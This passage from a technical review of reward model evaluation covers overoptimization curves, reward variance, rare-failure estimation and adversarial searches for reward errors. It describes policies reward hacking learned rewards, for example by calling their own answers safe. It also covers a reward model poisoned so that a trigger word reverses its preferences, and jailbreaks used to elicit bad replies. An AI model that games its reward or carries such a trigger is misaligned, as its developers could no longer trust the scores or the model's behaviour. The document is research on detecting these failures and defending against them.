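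The stricter score is also partly circular, because Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. When Gemini was itself tested as a judge, it had by far the lowest rate of spurious correctness, between 1.6% and 5.6%. Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators, but the score may still partly measure similarity to Gemini. The score also cannot be used for an ordinary reward model, which returns only a number.

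In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models' accuracy on individual preferences, using 2,830 pairs of replies. Both replies in each pair are of high general quality, but only one meets the particular user's needs. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs and by how well a 500-million-parameter policy performed when used with each one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised test sets.

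Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but these numbers do not support that claim. A random ranking of six models would reach a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time, and at least 0.26 about a third of the time. The confidence intervals Ma and colleagues give for each model's accuracy are narrow because there are many test pairs, but they do not account for the small number of reward models.

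### Overoptimization as an explanation

Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of replies, while optimisation moves a policy towards the replies that the reward model scores highest, including the ones it overrates. Gao and colleagues gave the first careful measurements of what follows, using GPT-3 models and the gold-reward design described earlier. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They found that two simple curves describe the gain in gold reward:

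$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much gold reward early optimisation brings, and $\beta$ measures how strongly further optimisation counteracts that gain. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

For best-of-N, the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws, and the gain is 1.25. Halving $\beta$ doubles the gain to 2.5 and moves the peak to 25 nats. Reaching that peak would take about 200 billion draws, more than anyone would ever sample, so no one would see the decline.

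Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000. This makes it one of the few real forecasts in the subject. They also varied one factor at a time:

- Larger reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, had a steadily lower $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same at every size, so a larger reward model mainly weakened the effect that turns gains into losses.
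- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data helped, and larger models generally improved faster. Going over the same data four times brought nothing, while four times as much data brought a clear improvement.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

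They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of model size and amount of training data. This is more encouraging than the later results, perhaps because all of their reward models came from one family and learned from the same gold reward. Test scores are probably more informative for models that differ only in size and amount of data than for models with different origins.

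Some of the gap between learned and true reward comes from plain noise. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of score then brings a fixed fraction of a point of true reward, on average. Wen and colleagues derive the relationship between this fraction and accuracy. They solve it numerically, but it reduces to a short formula. With accuracy $a$, the fraction is

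$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

The fraction is about 0.10 at 60% accuracy, 0.50 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%. If this kind of noise were the only problem, a developer would need to know only the accuracy, and true reward would keep rising with the score for any accuracy above 50%.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward fell, and they attribute most of the decline to distribution shift, the mismatch that Ackermann and colleagues later tried to correct. For example, longer answers may always be better within the range of lengths in the reward model's training data, but not beyond it. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, optimisation caused almost no decline for any of the learned rewards when they used one gold reward. When they used another, nearly all the learned rewards led to a clear decline, although their accuracies were similar.

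In later experiments by Aouad and colleagues, described above, a different curve, which depends on the number of comparisons, also fit gold-reward results closely. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the gold reward reached at a given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Their finding is compatible with the more recent experiments in which policies collapsed under a weak penalty or none, since stopping early is enough to prevent a collapse.

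Gao and colleagues gave two caveats that matter more now than in 2022. Their gold reward stands in for human judgement, so the curves leave out differences between annotators' choices and what people want. They also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and advised caution in extrapolating the curves to systems that could.

### Accurate reward models that give little to learn from

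Overoptimization explains how a policy can get worse under an accurate reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how it can fail to get better. In reinforcement learning, the size of each update depends on how far apart the scores of the policy's likely replies are. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

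Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate even when the variance of its scores is close to zero.

Suppose a policy gives three replies, A, B and C, with equal probability. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the average is 0.5. The policy keeps a number $\theta_y$ for each reply and gives the reply a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. One training step adds $3\,\pi(y)\,(\hat r(y) - \bar r)$ to each number, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. Three reward models then give these results:

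| Scores for A, B and C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | True reward after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.503 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.340 |

The perfectly accurate model takes about 30 steps to reach 0.6, while the second model reaches it in one. The third model has the same variance as the second and moves the policy just as fast, but in the wrong direction.

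Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but rescaling does not always work. A reward model may give widely different scores to replies that the policy almost never produces, and nearly equal scores to the likely ones. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for both the learned and the true reward, and for any language model that chooses tokens in the usual way. They also prove, for a simpler kind of policy like the one in the example, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrong. In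 that proof, the inaccurate model gives a very high score to one good reply and misranks nearly everything else.

To test this, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against six reward models, with a seventh model as the gold reward. Five of the six learned from different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from other models. For the sixth, they took the gold reward and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. After one pass through the prompts, these were the correlations with the gain in gold reward:

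| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own replies | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' replies | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The perfectly accurate model, whose scores were squeezed close together, did worse than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned rewards even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

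The negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the artificial sixth model. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own replies rose and fell together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects without the sixth. A more practical concern is that public benchmarks measure accuracy on other models' replies. The reward model trained only on such replies scored 76% on them and 59% on the policy's own. The one trained only on the policy's replies scored 63% on other models' replies and 66% on the policy's own, and had twice the variance. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like the first are poor at training policies and tend to cause reward hacking.

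This theory helps explain why accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N better than those of PPO. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The theory may also explain why a reward model's origin matters, because variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance and raised the learned reward most, but it was too inaccurate for this gain to carry over to the gold reward.

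Reward variance predicts how fast a policy will change during training, but not which policy training will produce. When training ran longer in the main experiment, policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving in gold reward sooner than policies trained on the gold reward directly, and some learned rewards could make the gold reward fall. A reward model with high variance and a few serious errors is more dangerous than one with low variance, which wastes computing time.

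### Measures built to forecast overoptimization

Newer measures are designed to count the errors that matter in training. Some of a reward model's errors do no harm in training and can even help, so *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) replaces plain accuracy with a version that weights each error by the harm it would do to reinforcement learning. Across several datasets and the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, this version usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

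Other measures track the training run itself. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained to answer legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out questions. It went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. *Better Call Reward* also measures the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over a moving window of recent answers. The correlation stayed near zero for most of the run and often fell below zero, so a rising proxy reward was no evidence of better answers.

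The decline started early, with accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions falling from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. This is probably an average per token, because a divergence that small over whole answers could change expected accuracy by at most about 6 points, and measured accuracy fell by 17. KL divergences from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a limit that was safe in one may not be safe in another.

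The moving correlation requires the right answer to every question in the window. Where those answers exist, it can help stop a bad run early, but a developer could also train on them directly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) looks for a signal in the policy's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while processing a text), which requires no right answers. In one case, a reward model had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, and the hidden states for eight overoptimized replies differed clearly from those for eight normal ones. Sixteen replies are too few to estimate how often such a detector would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. The method also detects overoptimization only after the policy has changed, rather than predicting it from the reward model.

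Measuring the reward model alone may not be enough to predict the results of training. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Pan, Liang and Lin point out that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the training algorithm, the data, the quality of value estimates and the way the policy samples its replies. The same reward model, with the same accuracy, can work well in one pipeline and badly in another. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to retrain it for one's own policy, instead of downloading the model.

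### What "downstream performance" leaves out

In nearly all of these studies, a good policy is one that scores well on tests of capability or preference. Malik and colleagues' seven best-of-16 tests cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and general chat, and Lai and colleagues use a similar mix. Ma and colleagues measure how well a reply meets a user's stated needs. Wen and colleagues, like Razin and colleagues, use the average score from another reward model.

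Rare harm barely changes averages of this kind. If a policy gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 prompts, and each such reply scores 0 instead of 100, the average falls by 0.01 points. The scores of the nine matched PPO runs differed by up to 1.2 points and had no consistent relationship to the benchmark. A reward model that caused such a failure could easily rank first in any of these comparisons.

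The closest thing to evidence about safety comes from Wen and colleagues, who calculated separate results for the safety prompts in the original RewardBench. Accuracy on these prompts had a rank correlation with average gold reward on the same prompts of 0.69 for best-of-N and 0.53 for PPO. But a policy that refuses slightly less politely and one that occasionally gives dangerous instructions can get the same average.

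RewardBench 2 has a safety domain, but none of the seven best-of-16 tests measures whether reward models that do well on it lead to safer behaviour. The safety prompts test whether a reward model prefers a refusal where one is appropriate, as with a request for instructions for building a homemade tattoo gun. Most recent language models refuse such requests, so Malik and colleagues had to use weaker models and simple jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) to obtain enough bad replies. They did not search for replies that a particular reward model overrates, as they would have for an adversarial test set.

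The best reward model in the paper gets 96.7% in this domain, misjudging 15 of the 450 prompts. The score would be the same whether those 15 were borderline cases or requests for serious harm. Even if a model made no errors on 450 prompts, its true error rate on replies like those in the benchmark could be up to about 0.7%, at 95% confidence, and an optimised policy's replies may be quite different from those.

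## Searching for rare and severe reward errors

Random testing can show that failures are uncommon, but people may use a deployed system so often that uncommon failures still happen many times. Developers can learn more by estimating how often rare failures occur, or by searching for the reward errors that cause them.

### What random testing can establish

Suppose a developer tests a policy on 10,000 independent prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.0003. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. Lowering the upper bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

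The bound applies only to the policy and mix of prompts tested. If the 10,000 replies came from the reference policy, best-of-100 could fail up to 100 times as often, or 3% of the time. The test would give no useful limit for a policy trained without a penalty. The mix of prompts also changes when new users arrive or existing users learn what makes the system fail. Even for the original policy and prompts, the bound assumes that the checker recognises every failure. If the checker misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.0006.

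Tests that take one reply per prompt also miss failures that more replies would reveal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 313 harmful requests and generated 10,000 replies to each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

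These counts depend heavily on the model that judged the replies. Even if every reply were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful replies more likely. They draw $k$ replies $y_i$ from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's probability of a harmful reply as

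$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the reply's probabilities under the original and unsafe versions, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. This is the same change of measure that gave the basic bound on reward error. If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

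Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around refusals. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimated probability for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A test of only one wording can therefore give a badly wrong estimate for other wordings of the same request.

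The lowest estimates are the least certain. The check used plain sampling with 10,000 replies per request, which is too few to confirm a probability of one in a million. An estimate can also be far too low if the unsafe version rarely writes a kind of harmful reply that the original occasionally writes.

Wu and Hilton studied failures that are rare because few prompts cause them. They ran three small language models on about 4 billion random prompts per test to find output tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling was the most accurate, but it has to find prompts that cause the failure.

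Their alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no such prompts. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and uses it to estimate the probability of the rare output. The better of two versions splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so 65,536 real samples can yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton use a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input to show why a method that doesn't need such prompts could help. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

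Recombining the parts gives the right answer only if they are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which works with the same range of probabilities, points out that the method ensures only that the parts are uncorrelated, so its estimate can be biased. The experiments also test far simpler cases than the failures developers worry about, since each prompt is a string of independently drawn tokens and each failure is a single token.

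Research on the subject has grown quickly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites seven other papers from 2026 that apply rare-event methods to language models. The studies described here estimate how often a finished policy fails, so a developer has to repeat the estimate after further training. To apply their methods to a reward model, the developer would count replies that the model scores highly but a trusted judge considers bad.

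### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that have not yet appeared in testing. For each prompt in a small sample, they measure the elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

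$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The worst of $n$ prompts should be near the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, so the forecast is

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest prompt has a probability of $10^{-4}$. Going from the worst of 100 prompts to the worst of 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4, and a straight-line extrapolation assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same. The forecast is then 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 6.5% for the worst of a million. A test that sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have shown no failure.

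The forecast is sensitive to a few measurements. If the riskiest prompt in the sample had an elicitation probability of $10^{-3}$ instead, the forecast for a million prompts would be 42%. Fitting the line to ten scores reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

The main test by Jones and colleagues used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

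Most of these tests measured the elicitation probability as the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two conditions for an accurate forecast. The line must stay nearly straight far beyond the sample, and the sample must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The second condition can easily fail. In one of the paper's experiments, the most dangerous kind made up 0.32% of prompts, so a sample of 44 would miss it about 87% of the time, while the 891 prompts used to represent deployment usually included some. If a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals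 little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for the rare prompts missing from the sample.

They also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

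Angell and colleagues had better results when they used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest. But they split the requests at random, so almost every request in the other 70% closely resembled one in the sample, and the second condition held by design.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. However, a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore block updates that would raise a prompt's risk score. They also warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, and recommend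 checking the trained model with tests not used in training.

### Training reward models on their own mistakes

Developers can also search for replies that a reward model misjudges and then retrain it on them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Adv-RM. They train a language model to write replies that one reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. They keep the replies on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly and pair each with an ordinary reply, which they label as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

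Humans don't label the new pairs, so the method depends on disagreement being a sign of a bad reply. In an experiment with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70 for replies from the search but only −0.05 for ordinary replies. Strong disagreement therefore helped identify bad replies, while the small differences between models on ordinary replies were mostly noise. This may be one reason penalising every disagreement in an ensemble has had mixed results.

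Bukharin and colleagues also ran the search on three leading public reward models. They compared it with ordinary policy training run for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The table shows the share of cases in which human judges confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse reply.

| Reward model | Adversarial search | Prolonged ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
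| Skywork (27 billion parameters) | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron (70 billion) | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 (340 billion) | 79% | 18% |

The reward models made crude errors. Skywork gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long replies with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to replies without punctuation. AI judges did not always notice these errors. For Llama-Nemotron, a judge with 405 billion parameters confirmed only 24% of them, while human judges confirmed 83%, so an automated test could miss most failures of this kind.

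The retraining experiments used smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models. Policies trained on the new reward models stayed better than the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a delay in reward hacking. Accuracy on the original RewardBench barely reflected this improvement, rising only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

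The whole process took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another. The search also avoids any reply that both reward models overrate, so the method misses these errors.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, need only one reward model. They take a policy that usually writes good replies and steer its choice of words towards low scores, to find good replies that the reward model underrates. They also steer a policy trained on reversed preferences towards high scores, to find bad replies that the reward model overrates. Because this method judges whether a reply is good or bad by how the policy that wrote it was trained, it could in principle find errors that all reward models share. But the policies learn from the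 same comparisons as the reward model, so they may also learn the same mistakes.

Pathmanathan and Huang created variants for only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, which increased one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on that dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, differences too small to distinguish from chance with 512 test pairs each. They then altered the test replies by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling or capitalising harmful words. The retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average than the originals, although capitalisation was an exception. Since the search did not target these changes, the benefit seems to extend somewhat beyond the errors it found, though Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that it extends to every style of rewording.

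### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

A reward model has an unstable preference if it ranks two replies correctly but reverses the ranking after a change that preserves their meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zürich, measures this for four reward models on two datasets, using only pairs that each model had ranked correctly. In one test, a language model reworded both replies up to 15 times, concentrating on the words that most affected the score. This reversed 28% to 64% of the preferences, depending on the reward model and dataset. In another test, the researchers added a short warning to the better reply and a short endorsement to the worse one, which reversed 24% to 99% of the preferences.

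These figures come from a deliberate search for reversals, so ordinary rewording would cause fewer. Some reversals in the second test may be reasonable, since a person might think less of a reply that includes a warning about itself. The endorsements are more worrying for training, because a policy could learn to earn reward by calling its own answers safe and helpful.

The researchers also tried to correct the scores without retraining the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into separate features, and trained a small correction on those features. On a harmlessness dataset, the correction restored 81% to 100% of the preferences reversed by added phrases but only 21% to 65% of those reversed by rewording. Added phrases were easier to correct because they leave a recognisable pattern, whereas rewording changes different words each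 time.

### What a failed search proves

Searching for reward errors gives a lower bound on a reward model's largest error but no upper bound. If the search finds a reply that the model overrates by 0.8, the largest error is at least 0.8. A search that finds nothing could have missed an error of any size.

One of the four reward models in the ETH Zürich study was trained on data in which someone had deliberately tampered with 10% of the examples, so that a particular word in the prompt would reverse the model's preferences. That word reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences on one dataset and 96.9% on the other. Yet on both datasets this model had the highest initial accuracy of the four, and rewording and added phrases each reversed the smallest share of its correct preferences, so a developer who ran only those tests would have chosen it as the most reliable.

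A successful search can also mislead developers because, as Jones and colleagues note, optimisation can find failures that are too rare to occur in practice. To decide how much a discovered error matters, developers still need to estimate how often the policy will encounter it.

A failed search for serious errors is useful evidence, even though it proves nothing about the worst case. Policy training is also a search with limited power, and a policy can exploit only the errors that its training finds. If a developer searches the same kinds of replies much harder than training does and finds no serious error, training is less likely to find one. For the three public reward models, the adversarial search succeeded in 79% to 100% of cases and prolonged training in 18% to 24%, which suggests that such a search is possible.

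But a search that is stronger than training overall can still be worse at finding some errors. Ordinary training raises a single reward model's score, so it can reach replies that a second model would also overrate, and Adv-RM avoids those replies. Wu and Hilton also note that training a model to withstand one search method generally gives it little protection against others. The comparison also changes if the policy is larger than the model that ran the search, or trains for much longer.

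A developer can partly measure a search's power by planting known errors in a copy of the reward model and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 19 of 20 but finds nothing in the real model, that is good evidence against errors of the same kind. To test whether the search can find hidden trigger words, the developer would have to think of that possibility and plant some.

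## Whether real errors are as bad as theory allows

No search finds every error in a reward model, so how cautious a developer needs to be depends partly on what the remaining errors are like. Worst-case theorems allow any errors within a stated limit. Finding out whether training produces errors near that limit requires measurement.

### The optimiser as a partial adversary

The main argument for worst-case reasoning is that optimisation leads policies to a reward model's errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, because high scores are easier to get there. A developer cannot average over the errors in those regions, because nobody knows how those errors are distributed.

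Selecting high-scoring replies favours those the reward model overrates, even when its errors are only the independent, normally distributed noise described earlier. If that noise varies as much as the true reward, the top-scored of 1,000 replies has an average error of about 2.3 standard deviations, compared with zero over all replies. But its true reward is also about 2.3 standard deviations above average.

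An adversary would not have allowed that gain in true reward. In the theorems, the adversary picks the true reward that does the most damage. In practice, the true reward and the reward model's errors already exist when optimisation starts, and the optimiser only picks replies to raise the score, not to lower true reward. Training would also never produce most of the functions the theorems cover. For example, the lower bound of Huang and colleagues uses a reward model that scores every reply 0, which no developer would keep.

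The two sides therefore disagree about whether an extreme score usually comes from a very good reply or a very large error. More optimisation helps in the first case and is useless or harmful in the second. When errors are independent of the true reward, which case holds depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

### Why heavy-tailed error defeats a KL penalty

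Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a quantity exceeds $t$. The quantity is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while distributions with power-law tails, such as $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$, are heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct one, pick a high threshold $t$ and make all the replies that score above it more likely, in equal proportion, until their total probability is $c/t$. Each of them scores more than $t$, so the average score rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most about

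$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

Because the tail is heavy, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ is eventually smaller than $at$ for any positive $a$, so the divergence is eventually smaller than $ac$. The divergence therefore approaches zero as the threshold rises, while the gain in score does not shrink.

Suppose scores have the tail $t^{-3}$ and the new policy puts 1% of its probability on replies scoring above 1,000. Its average score rises by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original policy. Putting a probability of one in 100,000 on replies scoring above a million gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

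The second policy behaves like the reference policy 99,999 times out of 100,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, the second policy's average true reward therefore stays close to the reference policy's, even though its average learned reward is much higher. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Increasing the weight of the penalty does not help, because the divergence can be as small as necessary.

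They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

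The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase the reward and the divergence together. They expect more trouble when a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target, because a policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme.

### Measuring the tails of two reward models

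Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They had each model score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 short replies from Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

OpenAssistant's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on chat replies were both approximately normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

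Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence they found scored only 2.2, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from the chat model but would raise the average score by less than 0.03. At the same divergence, best-of-N sampling could pick the highest-scoring of about 1.7 million replies.

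This is good evidence that a developer using these two reward models would not have met the extreme failure in the theorem. It is weaker evidence about other reward models, or about these two under stronger optimisation. A sample of 16,000 replies reveals little about events much rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy can concentrate on a one-in-16,000 event by moving about 9.7 nats from its reference policy. One of the policies that Xu and colleagues trained was 114 nats from its reference policy. The adversarial search looked beyond the sample, but Kwa and colleagues note that a stronger search might find what theirs missed.

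They also measured the learned reward rather than its error, which nobody can observe. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, since large errors would otherwise have to cancel against equally large true rewards. Kwa and colleagues warn that later systems may differ, because many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that trades stocks might receive its profit as a reward, and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

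### Light tails are not enough

A developer can remove a heavy tail by squashing all scores into the range from 0 to 1, which leaves their order unchanged. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, although squashing a trader's profits would also remove the incentive to avoid enormous losses. But in the earlier example of 1,000 replies, all the scores lie between 0 and 1, and full optimisation still returns the harmful reply. Light tails mean that reaching a high average score requires a large KL divergence, but they do not ensure that high-scoring replies are good.

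In experiments by Gao and colleagues, overoptimization lowered the gold reward. This should not have happened if reward errors were light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true reward, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* how much dependence between the error and the true reward matters for best-of-N. They first assume that the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. With normal errors, drawing more replies always helps. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the gains level off. With power-law errors, the average true reward of the chosen reply eventually falls back to that of a random reply.

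The spread of normally distributed errors can depend on the true reward. In that case, as best-of-N draws more replies, the true reward of the reply it chooses approaches whichever level has the most variable errors. If the errors vary most on the worst replies, best-of-N ends up choosing those replies, even though every error is light-tailed.

In simulations of six versions of this case with up to 512 draws, the true reward clearly declined in four. In the most severe, it fell by 1.9 standard deviations from its peak and ended below random choice. A reward model can fail this way and still do well on an accuracy test, since one of the failing versions ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

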